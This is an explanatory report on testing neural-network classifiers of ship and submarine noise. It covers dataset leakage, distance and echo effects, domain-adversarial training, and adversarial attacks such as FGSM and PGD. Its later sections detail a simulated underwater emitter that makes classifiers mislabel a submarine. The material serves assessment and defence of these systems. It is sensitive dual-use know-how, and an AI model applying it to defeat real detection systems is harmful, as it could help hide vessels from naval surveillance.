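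The evidence on speed is only indirect. Hashemi and colleagues trained a second program to predict whether Swin had classified a clip correctly, using facts about the ship but no audio. Always answering "yes" would be right 61.7% of the time. The program was right 62.7% of the time when given the ship's speed, 67.8% when given its length, and 72.5% when given both. But fast ships differ from slow ones in other ways too, so these figures do not show what happens when one ship slows down. A direct test would record the same ship at several speeds, train the classifier on some speeds and test it on the others.

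Distance changes the balance of frequencies in a ship's sound as well as its loudness, because seawater absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones. VTUAD comes in three versions, with ships up to 2, 3 or 4 km away. Elsborg, Vegge and Bhowmik (2025), in *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks*, report that an earlier system reached 93–95% accuracy on each version separately but 84% on all three together. Their own network, which adjusts its frequency filters during training, reached 96.6% on all three together. Of its 96 filters, roughly the 60 lowest in frequency helped tell tugs from background in the 2 km version, but only about the lowest 10 did so reliably in the 4 km version.

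Neither figure isolates the effect of distance on accuracy. Hashemi and colleagues found the worst leakage in the VTUAD dataset, so a score of 96.6% on it is weak evidence of accuracy on new ships. Part of the earlier system's ten-point drop may also come from the labels, since a vessel 3.9 km away counts as a ship in the widest version, while one 4.1 km away can be part of the "background" in the narrowest. The earlier system also labelled 6% of tug clips as background. In a search for submarines, that kind of error would be a miss, whereas confusing a tanker with a cargo ship would hardly matter.

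The seabed and the surface reflect sound, so a hydrophone receives echoes along with the direct signal. Hu and colleagues simulate the simplest case with one echo, 60% as strong as the direct sound x(t) and 4 milliseconds later:

y(t) = x(t) + 0.6 × x(t − 4 ms)

At 250 Hz, an echo delayed by 4 milliseconds arrives one full cycle behind the direct sound. The two are in step, so the pressure rises to 1.6 times its original value, a gain of 4 dB. At 125 Hz, the same delay is half a cycle, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound and leaves 0.4 times the pressure, a loss of 8 dB. Two tonals that left the ship equally strong now differ by 12 dB, although nothing on board has changed. The water's temperature and salinity also matter because they bend the path of the sound.

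The simulation also included background noise and altered hydrophones, but the researchers do not report how much accuracy fell under each condition separately. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (Qian, An and colleagues, 2026) shows how a test could separate such conditions, with different test sets for strong noise, unfamiliar waters, unfamiliar signal settings and real sea trials. The best network's accuracy fell from 95.3% in familiar conditions to an average of 74.6% under the three simulated shifts, but it reached 91.1% and 94.9% in two sea trials. The test design would carry over to ships, but the percentages do not, because the study used artificial signals, mostly those of underwater communication, which are far more regular than machinery noise.

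Background noise can mislead a network even when it does not drown out the ship. In *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition*, a network classified the wind in ShipsEar recordings into one of three levels with about 89% accuracy. If most of the tugs in a training set were recorded on windy days, a network could learn to treat the sound of wind as a sign of a tug. A similar problem can arise with DeepShip because it has no background class. Elsborg and colleagues point out that when researchers take background recordings from another dataset, a network can distinguish ships from background by detecting differences in the recording equipment.

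Every hydrophone also responds a little more strongly to some frequencies than to others. Cao and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding recordings of other ships to DeepShip's training data. For one network, adding recordings from the hydrophones used in DeepShip raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.2%, while adding recordings from other hydrophones raised it only to 66.0%. This is weak evidence that the equipment itself made the difference, because the results varied by about four to six percentage points between repetitions and the other hydrophones were in different places.

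Moving from DeepShip to ShipsEar changes the ships, the waters and the equipment at once. Huang and colleagues trained on DeepShip and tested on ShipsEar's passenger ships. Three standard networks that had scored 92–96% on DeepShip fell to 59–68% on five-second clips, and the adapted speech model fell from 99.3% to 80.3%. On whole recordings, the speech model reached 96.7% (29 of 30). But because the test included only passenger ships, a program that always answered "passenger ship" would have scored 100%. Hu and colleagues also moved from DeepShip to ShipsEar, but tested three ship types. A standard network scored 46.9%, and their own system, which keeps adjusting itself to the incoming sound, scored 74.8%.

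### Training a network to ignore its surroundings

If wind or distance misleads a network, engineers can try to train it to disregard them. One method is domain-adversarial training, in which a "domain" is a set of recordings made under similar conditions. The first part of the network turns the spectrogram into a list of numbers, called features, and two branches use them. One branch names the type of ship. The other, called the discriminator, guesses the domain, for example whether the day was calm or windy. *Sample-Efficient Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Speech Recognition Systems* (2023) gives the quantity to minimise as

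L = L_t − αL_a

L_t is the error in the main task, L_a is the discriminator's error, and α sets how much L_a counts. Because of the minus sign, the shared part of the network can lower the total by increasing the discriminator's error, while the discriminator trains to reduce it. A gradient reversal layer, explained in *Domestic sound event detection by shift consistency mean-teacher training* (2022), achieves this by passing the features forward unchanged but flipping the sign of the corrections that travel back from the discriminator. If the method works perfectly, the features no longer contain information about whether the day was windy, so the other branch cannot use the wind as a clue to the ship.

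*Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* applies a variant of this to ShipsEar. Training alternates between giving both branches the correct labels and giving the second branch random labels for wind, water depth or distance. The random labels push the shared features to stop distinguishing those conditions. Accuracy on twelve classes rose from 77.4% to 81.0% with distance, 80.4% with wind and 79.8% with depth.

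The best of these gains is only about three more correct answers on a test set of 84 sound clips. The adversarial stage also removed little of the information about wind, since the trained network could still identify the wind level in 87% of cases, compared with 89% without that stage. The approach is sensible, but this experiment is too small to show how much it would help on new ships in new waters.

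The word "adversarial" in these names can mislead a buyer. It refers to the discriminator, a part of the same program used only to improve training. The discriminator does not look for changes to the sound that would produce a wrong answer, and the ShipsEar experiment includes no attack. *Adversarial Training for EM Classification Networks* (2020) combines domain-adversarial training with a separate method, robust training, which does train on slightly altered inputs. A supplier who advertises an "adversarially trained" sonar classifier could mean either method, so an assessor should ask which.

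### Average error and worst-case error

A test on new ships and a test against an attack measure different quantities. If x is a recording, y its correct label and f(x) the classifier's answer, they are:

Average error = the share of recordings for which f(x) ≠ y

Worst-case error = the share of recordings for which f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one change δ no larger than ε

The limit ε is the size of the largest change the adversary may make. A recording adds to the average error if the classifier mislabels the unaltered recording, and to the worst-case error if the classifier mislabels any permitted version of it. Since the unaltered recording is one of the permitted versions, the worst-case error on a set of recordings can never be lower than the average error on the same set, and it can be far higher.

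A classifier can pass years of trials in bad weather without anyone having tried the few changes that would defeat it. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel of a spectrogram by either +1 or −1, adds up the results, and labels the ship a tug if the total is above zero. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the movements cancel, and the total typically shifts by 0.01 × √50,176, or about 2.2. An adversary who knows the signs can move every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction, which shifts the total by 0.01 × 50,176, or about 502. A tug with a total of 50 would almost always keep its label under the noise but would always lose it to the adversary, even though each pixel moves by the same amount in both cases. Real networks are not simple sums, and natural changes such as echoes move many pixels together, so the 224-fold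 difference is only an illustration.

Resistance to small, deliberately chosen changes does not guarantee good results at sea either. A test might prove that no change of up to 1 dB per pixel can alter a classifier's output, but the single echo described above weakens some frequencies by 8 dB, far more than the test covered. A program that labels every sound "cargo ship" would resist all perturbations and still be useless.

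An assessor therefore has to measure both the errors a classifier makes without interference and the errors an attack causes, preferably on the same recordings and with no ship in both the training and test sets. The attack test should include only recordings that the classifier identifies correctly without interference. At UniqueShip's 66.5% accuracy, that would be 665 out of 1,000. If a perturbation leaves 400 of those correct, it has caused 265 errors, or about 40% of the 665. The other 335 recordings do not count as successes for the adversary because the classifier already got them wrong.

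## Testing small changes to the spectrogram

To estimate a classifier's worst-case error, researchers usually use full knowledge of its parameters to attack it on a computer. They take recordings that the classifier identifies correctly and set a limit, ε, on how much any value in the spectrogram may change. They calculate a change within that limit that is meant to make the classifier err, add it to the spectrogram and run the classifier again. Repeating the test with several limits gives a curve of accuracy against ε. Because researchers change the spectrogram directly, without playing or recording any sound, the test represents an adversary with logical access as well as white-box knowledge.

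The harmful change is hard to find by trial and error. A spectrogram with 512 time frames and 128 frequency bands has 65,536 values. Even if each value could only move up or down by exactly ε, there would be 2 to the power 65,536 possible changes, far too many to try. But someone who knows the classifier's parameters can calculate which way to move each value.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a quick way to do this by starting from a very simple classifier, one that computes a linear score:

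s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the values in the spectrogram, the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b are the parameters, and a high score means "tug". If an adversary adds ηᵢ to each value xᵢ, the score changes by the sum of all the products wᵢηᵢ. To lower the score as far as possible, the adversary moves every value by the full ε, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each value then takes ε × |wᵢ| off the score. If m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, the total fall is

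ε × m × n

Each value changes by at most ε, regardless of the spectrogram's size, but the score falls further as n, the number of values, increases.

Suppose the spectrogram has 65,536 values, the average weight is 0.001 and ε is 0.06. The score falls by 0.06 × 0.001 × 65,536, or about 3.93. With two classes, softmax gives "tug" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score, so a confidence of 95% corresponds to a score of about 2.94. Subtracting 3.93 leaves −0.99, which gives a probability of about 27%, and the classifier no longer labels the ship a tug. A change of 0.045 per value would be enough to lower the probability to 50%.

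Random changes mostly cancel out, as they did in the earlier example with weights of +1 and −1. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the score typically moves by only 0.06 × 0.001 × √65,536, or about 0.015, and the confidence stays within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%.

A neural network has no single weight for each value of the spectrogram, so the method uses slopes instead. The loss, L, is the measure of error that training reduces, and it is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss is a list showing how quickly L rises as each of the 65,536 values rises. A computer can obtain the whole list in one backward pass through the network, much as it does in training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

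x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In this formula, x is the original spectrogram, y is its correct label, θ represents the network's parameters, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives the most damaging change possible. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, using images with pixel values between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.25, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read such images. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images altered to fool it.

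For a neural network, the formula is only an approximation, and it may be a rough one. Many networks behave like a patchwork of linear pieces, so the slopes change whenever an input crosses from one piece into another. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its altered version lie on different pieces, though they would lie on the same one if the formula were accurate. It also reports that the FGSM direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. The worked example therefore cannot predict how large a change a real network will withstand, though it does show how tiny changes can add up.

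Researchers still disagree about why small changes can fool classifiers. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and an adversary can disturb one by slightly activating many others. Among toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, those with more overlap were more vulnerable. Their evidence from ResNet18, a widely used image network, is indirect because nobody can yet measure or adjust this overlap directly in a full-sized network. An assessor can count a classifier's errors without knowing their cause, but should not rely on a single step along the slopes, which may change along the way.

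### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is normally smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any value beyond the limit back to the nearest permitted value. The name "descent" is slightly confusing because the attack increases the loss, which is the same as descending the negative of the loss.

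Suppose a value starts at 0.50 and can change by at most 0.06, in steps of 0.02. If its slope stays positive, the value moves to 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56. A fourth step would take it to 0.58, so the projection returns it to 0.56. If the slope turns negative after two steps, the value goes back from 0.54 to 0.52. FGSM would have moved it straight to 0.56, where it might have helped the classifier.

The result can depend on the starting point, so a careful tester starts from several random points within the limit and keeps the worst outcome. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that no other gradient-based method will find much more damaging changes.

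They also acknowledge that PGD might miss isolated, more damaging changes. The worst-case error rate is therefore at least as high as the error rate under PGD. If PGD makes a sonar classifier fail on 60% of recordings, the worst case is 60% or higher. If PGD finds no errors, the classifier has passed a demanding test, but this doesn't prove it safe.

### Results on recordings of ships

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), from China's National University of Defense Technology, applied both methods to ship noise in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*. They describe their study as the first adversarial attack in this field. They cut ShipsEar and DeepShip recordings into five-second pieces and turned each piece into a mel-spectrogram of 512 by 128 values, the size used in the worked example. ShipsEar supplied 1,440 pieces in five classes, including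 background noise, and DeepShip supplied 10,000 pieces in its usual four classes.

The researchers attacked four networks. Two are convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet169, and two are Transformers, STM and UATRT, which divide the spectrogram into patches and compare every patch with every other. The researchers trained each network five times and attacked the most accurate version. They counted an attack as successful if the network gave any wrong label.

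Without an attack, all four networks exceeded 90% accuracy on ShipsEar, and accuracy on DeepShip was about 78%. The table gives their accuracy on ShipsEar for three values of α. For FGSM, α is the full change to each spectrogram value. For PGD, it is the size of one step, and the researchers don't give the overall limit or the number of steps.

| Network | FGSM, α = 0.01 | FGSM, α = 0.03 | FGSM, α = 0.06 | PGD, α = 0.01 | PGD, α = 0.03 | PGD, α = 0.06 |
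|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.5% | 38.3% | 13.2% | 83.8% | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| DenseNet169 | 67.9% | 20.3% | 5.5% | 53.1% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| STM | 31.6% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 23.3% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| UATRT | 15.9% | 0% | 0% | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

On DeepShip, every network fell below 20% at the largest change, and PGD brought ResNet18, DenseNet169 and UATRT close to zero. PGD did more damage than FGSM throughout the table, except where UATRT had already reached 0%. This is probably not due to a looser limit on the size of PGD's changes, because by the researchers' own measure its perturbations were weaker than FGSM's in 21 of 24 comparisons on ShipsEar.

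Under large perturbations, STM's accuracy levels off near 20%. Guessing among five classes would also give 20%, and always answering "background" would score 22% on these test pieces. Feng and colleagues conclude from the plateau that STM is the more robust network against large perturbations, but accuracy that low offers a navy no protection. UATRT's accuracy falls to 0%, which is worse than guessing, because the attack steers each recording away from its correct label.

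The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Under attack, the networks labelled many tankers as cargo ships, but some of the errors on ShipsEar would be more serious in a search for submarines. In the examples that Feng and colleagues display, ResNet18 labelled two ship spectrograms as background, which would be misses. One was from the class of fishing boats, tugs and dredgers, and the other was from the class of ocean liners and ro-ro ships. It also labelled background noise as an ocean liner or ro-ro ship, which would be a false alarm.

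The accuracy without an attack is probably inflated by the kind of data leakage that Hashemi and colleagues measured. Feng and colleagues assigned 70% of the five-second pieces to training and 30% to testing. They do not describe how they chose the pieces, but DeepShip's 10,000 pieces divide into exactly 7,000 and 3,000, with slightly different numbers from each class, as they would if individual pieces were drawn at random. Leakage does not undermine the finding that small changes cause errors. It may even make the networks look harder to fool than they are, because a network's predictions are usually less certain for ships absent from its training data, so smaller changes might be enough to cause errors.

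### Comparing networks and input features

The study's rankings are less certain than its main result because the same α was a proportionally larger change for the Transformers than for the convolutional networks. Before training, the researchers rescaled the spectrograms to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1 for the convolutional networks and 0.5 for the Transformers. A change of 0.01 is therefore 1% of the standard deviation for the convolutional networks and 2% for the Transformers.

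At α = 0.01, the Transformers did far worse than the convolutional networks, and Feng and colleagues conclude that Transformers are more vulnerable to small perturbations. It would be fairer to compare the Transformers at 0.01 with the convolutional networks at 0.02, because those changes are equal relative to the spread. Under FGSM, the accuracies are then 62.4% for ResNet18, 36.3% for DenseNet169, 31.6% for STM and 15.9% for UATRT. Under PGD, DenseNet169 drops to 12.0%, below STM's 23.3%. Much of the apparent difference between the two kinds of network may therefore come from the scaling.

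The researchers also tested the scaling and found that a standard deviation of 1 generally gave better accuracy under attack than 0.5. They suggest that the smaller spread amplifies high-frequency perturbations. A simpler explanation is that the attack at 0.5 was twice as strong relative to the data. However, STM did better at 0.5 when its input was cepstral coefficients and α was above 0.025, which does not fit this explanation.

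Cepstral coefficients are another way of describing a sound. The computer takes the logarithm of the mel-spectrogram and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes each frame's curve of power against frequency as a sum of smooth waves. The first few coefficients capture the curve's broad shape. With this input and no attack, three of the networks scored about 92% on ShipsEar, and STM scored nearly 90%. The networks resisted small perturbations better than they did with mel-spectrograms, particularly when α was below 0.04. When α was 0.06, the convolutional networks still fell below 20% and the Transformers below 30%.

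Feng and colleagues credit the transform, which compresses the frequency information and so may remove part of the perturbation. This is plausible, but the attack seems to have altered the coefficients themselves, and changing a coefficient by 0.06 does not change the sound by the same amount as changing a mel-spectrogram value by 0.06. A fairer test would feed the same altered sound to both systems. If only spectrograms are available, an assessor should at least state the perturbation limit in decibels, before any rescaling.

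### How small the changes were

Feng and colleagues call perturbations up to α = 0.06 imperceptible for two reasons. The altered spectrograms looked almost the same as the originals, with specks visible only at larger values of α. The researchers also calculated signal-to-noise ratios of 14 to 25 dB for the perturbations and concluded that people could not hear them. But the ratios compare values in two images, and nobody tested the conclusion by listening because the experiment produced no altered sound.

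The ratios also don't match the stated formula, which divides the power of the signal by the power of the perturbation. FGSM moves every value by exactly α, so raising α from 0.01 to 0.06 multiplies the perturbation's power by 36 and should lower the ratio by 15.6 dB. The published ratios fall by only 7.0 to 8.4 dB. Using amplitudes instead of powers in the formula would give a fall of 7.8 dB, so the researchers may have done that by mistake. In that case the perturbations were smaller than the table suggests, but a reader cannot treat the figures as signal-to-noise ratios in water.

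As a rough conversion, suppose the spectrogram's values are in decibels with a standard deviation of 10 dB, a figure invented for this example. A change of 0.06 then raises or lowers each value by 0.6 dB for the convolutional networks and 1.2 dB for the Transformers. To raise one part of the spectrogram by 0.6 dB, a sound that arrives exactly in step with the ship's own needs about 7% of its pressure, or a level 23 dB lower. A listener might well fail to notice such a change, but testing this would mean playing operators the original and altered sounds and asking whether they can tell them apart.

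### Comparison with random noise

Feng and colleagues did not test random changes of the same size, so their experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from the choice of direction. *Signal Adversarial Examples Generation for Signal Detection Network via White-Box Attack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes this comparison, but for a different kind of network. This network finds signals in a spectrogram and draws a box around each one, as similar networks do with objects in photographs. The signals appear to be radio communications, since the system takes 6.4 million samples a second.

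Li and colleagues tried to make the signals disappear from the network's output. They limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each value, which allows an adversary to concentrate the change in a few places. They measured size as the square root of the sum of squared values, and kept the change below 1% or 2% of the original spectrogram's size. The table shows the results at 2% for PGD and for a one-step attack that follows the gradient itself instead of only its signs.

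| Change to the spectrogram | Signals found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Random noise | 78.3% | 81.8% |
| One-step attack | 53.9% | 51.9% |
| PGD | 53.4% | 50.7% |

Without interference, the network missed about 22 of every 100 signals. PGD raised this to about 47, while random noise of the same size made almost no difference. Even with the limit at 10%, random noise raised misses only to about 25. In this experiment, the direction of the change caused almost all the additional misses, as expected from the linear example.

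At the 1% limit, the network found 67.3% of the signals under PGD, compared with 62.4% under the one-step attack. PGD's many small steps should do at least as well as one large step within the same limit, so better settings for PGD would probably have caused more misses.

An adversary may not need the gradient. *A Black-Box Query Adversarial Attack Method for Signal Detection Networks* describes an attack that submits altered signals to the network and judges success by the share of targets the network no longer detects. The attack perturbs only the strongest parts of the signal, without losing effectiveness.

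Few studies of this kind use ship noise. In *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*, Aubard, Madureira and colleagues (2024) compare their survey with eight earlier ones, none of which covered adversarial attacks. Only one of the eight dealt with passive sonar, and their own survey concentrates on images made with active sonar. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) lists deliberate attacks among the threats to underwater systems but notes that representative examples are hard to generate for underwater sound. It calls bubbles and sharp temperature layers that confuse a system "naturally adversarial", though these are distribution shifts rather than attacks. The evidence for ship classifiers therefore still comes mostly from Feng and colleagues, a single research group that attacked each network with full knowledge of its parameters.

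### Whether a sound could produce the altered spectrogram

A network accepts any grid of 65,536 numbers, but a hydrophone can supply only grids that a sound can produce. Frames normally overlap, so a sound that changes one frame also changes the next. The mel filters overlap too, so power at one frequency usually counts towards two neighbouring bands. FGSM does not account for these overlaps and may raise one value while lowering all those around it, a pattern that perhaps no sound can produce exactly.

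A matching sound might exist for many alterations to the spectrogram, because five seconds of sound at Feng and colleagues' rate of 16,000 samples a second contains 80,000 values, more than the spectrogram's 65,536. The count alone does not settle whether one exists, and Feng and colleagues did not try to construct one. Anyone converting a mel-spectrogram back into sound would also have to supply the phase, the position of each wave within its cycle, which the mel-spectrogram omits.

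Li and colleagues converted their altered spectrograms back into waveforms. They changed only the strength of the signal at each time and frequency, kept the original phase, and reversed the Fourier transform. Even with no perturbation, this conversion changed the waveform by an average of 4.7%, measured in the same way as the change to the spectrogram. A PGD change of 2% in the spectrogram became a change of 9.7% in the waveform, and a change of 10% became one of 52%. For the 2% spectrogram change, the change to the waveform had about 1% of the original signal's energy on average and 3% in the worst case.

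The detection results appear to come from these waveforms. If so, enough of the changes to a spectrogram can survive conversion to a waveform to hide signals from a network. Conversion error alone probably did not cause the misses, because the network performed well with random noise at the 10% limit.

The experiment was an easy case, however, because each of Li and colleagues' frames shared only 48 of its 2,048 samples with the next, or about 2%. They could therefore change neighbouring frames almost independently. In the ship spectrograms of Xie and colleagues, successive frames share half their samples, so a perturbation calculated for such a spectrogram could lose more of its effect in the conversion.

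One remedy is to calculate the change for the waveform itself, so that every result is a possible sound. Feng and colleagues cite a 2017 attack on a speech classifier that did this. But editing a waveform on a computer is still easier than adding sound to a ship's noise in the water. An added sound can lower a value in the spectrogram only if it arrives out of step with the ship's noise and cancels part of it. An adversary working on a computer has the ship's exact waveform and can align the two perfectly. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) removes this advantage in a simulation where a separate source emits the perturbing sound, which travels through the water before reaching the network.

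## Testing whether sound sent through water can cause the same error

An adversary with only physical access has to send any added sound through the water to the hydrophone. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, audio attacks in general are harder when the attacker has to broadcast a sound while someone else is recording.

In *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, Robert Bassett, Austin Van Dellen and Anthony Austin of the US Naval Postgraduate School simulated an underwater attack of this kind. A submarine tries to pass a hydrophone whose neural network labels each spectrogram "malicious" or "benign", while a separate emitter near the submarine plays a sound. The researchers searched for sounds that would make the network choose the wrong label, and succeeded in all but one of more than 2,300 attempts.

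### The layout of the simulation

The simulated sea is a two-dimensional square, 100 metres on each side. With coordinates in metres from one corner, the submarine is fixed at (5, 75), the emitter at (9.75, 68.75) and the detector at (52.5, 12.5).

The detector is 47.5 metres across and 62.5 metres down from the submarine. The emitter is on the straight line between them, a tenth of the way to the detector, at 4.75 metres across and 6.25 metres down from the submarine. It is 7.9 metres from the submarine and 70.7 metres from the detector.

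### From the emitted sound to the network's answer

The wave equation describes how sound spreads through the square:

∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + q(x, t)

Here u is the sound pressure at point x and time t, and c is the speed of sound, which the researchers set at 1,525 metres per second. The term ∇²u compares the pressure at a point with the average pressure just around it. Where the pressure is lower than in the surrounding water, it accelerates upwards, and where it is higher, it accelerates downwards, so a disturbance at one point travels outwards as a wave. The last term, q, is the sound that the two sources add:

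q(x, t) = f(t) δ(x − xᵢ) + g(t) δ(x − xₛ)

The submarine emits g(t) from xₛ, and the emitter plays f(t) from xᵢ. The function δ is close to zero everywhere except around one point, so each source acts only at its own position. The water starts silent, and the edges of the square absorb almost all the sound that reaches them.

The detector at x_d receives s(t) = u(x_d, t), a mixture of both sounds. It converts this into a spectrogram in decibels:

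ŝ = 10 log₁₀|Fs|²

F is the short-time Fourier transform. The network Φ then estimates from ŝ the probability that the sound is malicious. The adversary looks for the f(t) that maximizes the loss L(Φ(ŝ), y), where y is the correct label. With two classes, this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the correct label is "malicious" and the network gives it a probability of 99%, the loss is 0.01. If that probability falls to 0.01%, the loss rises to 9.2.

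A real loudspeaker cannot play every frequency, so the researchers added a condition:

PFf = 0

The matrix P picks out the forbidden frequencies, and the condition requires the emitter's sound to contain none of them. The researchers allowed frequencies from 100 to 6,000 Hz. The upper limit made no difference, because a simulation with 6,000 time steps per second can represent frequencies only up to 3,000 Hz. The lower limit kept the emitter from producing the deepest tones in the experiment.

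Much like projected gradient descent, the search follows gradients, but it adjusts the emitted sound instead of the spectrogram. One second of f(t) has 6,000 numbers, while the spectrogram has 12,126 values (129 frequencies by 94 time frames). An attack that changes the spectrogram directly can end on one that no sound could produce. This search avoids that problem because it calculates every spectrogram from a sound that has crossed the simulated water.

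### Calculating the water's effect only once

Simulating the water is the slow part. The researchers divided the square into 23,270 small triangles with 11,836 corner points, and the computer has to calculate the pressure at each corner point for each of 6,000 steps. This makes about 71 million values, and a simple search would recalculate all of them every time it adjusted the emitter's sound.

The adversary needs only the values at the detector. In matrix form, the received sound is

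s = DᵀA⁻¹(Bf + Cg)

B and C place the two sounds at their sources, A⁻¹ carries them through the water, and Dᵀ keeps only the pressure at the detector. The simple method starts from the right: it takes one particular f, simulates the whole square and then discards almost everything. The researchers start from the left. They first calculate Yᵀ = DᵀA⁻¹, which does not depend on f, and then use

s = Yᵀ(Bf + Cg)

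for as many versions of f as they like. Y is the solution of the adjoint equation, AᵀY = D, which in effect runs the simulation backwards from the detector.

The way a single click arrives at the detector is enough to calculate how any other sound from the same emitter will arrive, using only multiplication and addition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a click of strength 1 reaches the detector two steps later with strength 0.5, followed by an echo of 0.2 one step after that. If the emitter plays 2 at step one and −1 at step two, the detector receives 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 at step three, 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.1 at step four, and −1 × 0.2 = −0.2 at step five.

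One simulation supplies nearly all of Y, even though Y has about 6,000 columns, one for each moment at which the detector listens. This is because if the emitter plays the same click later, the click arrives later by the same amount and is otherwise unchanged. The detector must stay in place for this to work, but the submarine and the emitter could move.

Once Y was available, calculating the loss for one version of the sound took between 0.05 and 0.10 seconds, compared with almost 7 seconds by the simple method. The loss calculation was 67 to 137 times faster, depending on the network, and calculating the slopes was 87 to 118 times faster. If all 2,329 searches had needed 100 steps each, the simple method would have taken about 35 days. The researchers completed the searches in a few hours on one computing cluster node with two eight-core processors.

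Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle to such an attack, at least in a simple model of the sea. The researchers say that one simulation in a more realistic model could take several hours on specialised hardware. The shortcut would then matter even more, because an adversary would need only one simulation for each position of the detector.

### Training the three networks

Each sound the networks had to classify was a single pure tone, which is much simpler than a real signature. The tones covered 80 frequencies, from 10 to 800 Hz in steps of 10 Hz. The researchers labelled tones up to 400 Hz malicious, to represent the submarine, and higher tones benign.

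The researchers calculated how each tone would sound at the detector, then made 40 spectrograms of it, each with different random noise, for a total of 3,200 training spectrograms. They used another 800, ten for each tone, to decide when to stop training, and a further 800 for the attacks. The networks were Inception V3, GoogLeNet and VGG-19, image classifiers from the mid-2010s that had already been trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The researchers replaced and retrained only the final layers, a method similar to the one Hashemi and colleagues used for ship recordings.

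Without the emitter, all three networks classified more than 95% of the 800 spectrograms correctly. These spectrograms contained the same 80 tones with fresh noise, from a source that never moved, so the result doesn't measure how well the networks would classify an unfamiliar vessel. The few errors may have involved tones close to the 400 Hz boundary, because the spectrogram's rows are about 23 Hz apart and tones of 400 and 410 Hz are both strongest in the same row.

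### What the emitter achieved

The researchers attacked every spectrogram that a network had classified correctly. Each search began with a silent emitter and ran for at most 100 steps. The computer checked the network's answer every ten steps and stopped the search if the answer was wrong.

| Network | Accuracy without the emitter | Accuracy with the emitter | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
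| Inception V3 | 97.75% | 0% | 782 of 782 |
| GoogLeNet | 97.50% | 0% | 780 of 780 |
| VGG-19 | 95.88% | 0.125% | 766 of 767 |

About half of these successes were the reverse of the scenario, because half of the tones were benign and the emitter caused false alarms for those. This hardly affects the result, because the success rate was so high. Inception V3 and GoogLeNet mislabelled every malicious tone that they had previously classified correctly. Strictly speaking, these errors are misidentifications, because the networks always received a tone and only had to classify its type.

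In two of the paper's examples, a weak added sound is enough to fool the classifier. In the first, the submarine emits a 260 Hz tone with an amplitude of 1, and Inception V3 is 99.0% confident that it is malicious. Adding the emitter's sound, which has an amplitude of about 0.1 and about a hundredth of the tone's power, reduces that confidence to 0.01%. In the second, a sound nearly 20 times weaker than a 70 Hz tone reduces GoogLeNet's confidence from 95.7% to 0.01%. The altered spectrograms look almost the same as the originals.

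These are two examples out of more than 2,300. The researchers report that many of the other sounds were also much weaker than the submarine's, but they give no average or maximum. They relied on stopping early to keep the sounds weak, rather than setting a fixed limit on strength like the ε in the spectrogram tests. The 0% in the table therefore means that some sound within the allowed frequencies fooled the network every time, but it doesn't show how often a sound 20 dB weaker than the submarine's would have been enough. Some of the sounds may also have been stronger than necessary, because the network's answer changes well before it reaches 99.99% confidence in the wrong label.

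The networks performed well despite the random noise in their test data, which suggests that the pattern of the emitted sound mattered more than its strength. Playing random sounds of the same strength through the same emitter would have tested this directly, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

The researchers conclude that neural networks are unsuitable for tasks in which a capable adversary can manipulate the input and errors have severe consequences. Their result gives designers good reason to test for physical attacks, but it is a narrow basis for a general conclusion about neural networks, because a much simpler program would have resisted the attack in the first example. A program that found the loudest frequency and checked whether it was above 400 Hz would still have found the tone at 260 Hz, as would a person looking at the spectrogram.

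### Why a weak sound can matter on a decibel scale

The paper does not explain why such faint sounds are enough. Part of the answer probably lies in the logarithm that turns power into decibels. When an added sound is in phase, meaning that its peaks coincide with those of the sound already there, the two amplitudes add up. Adding 0.1 to a tone with an amplitude of 1 changes its level by

20 × log₁₀(1.1 / 1) = 0.8 dB

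Adding the same 0.1 at a quiet frequency, where the amplitude is only 0.01, changes the level there by

20 × log₁₀(0.11 / 0.01) = 20.8 dB

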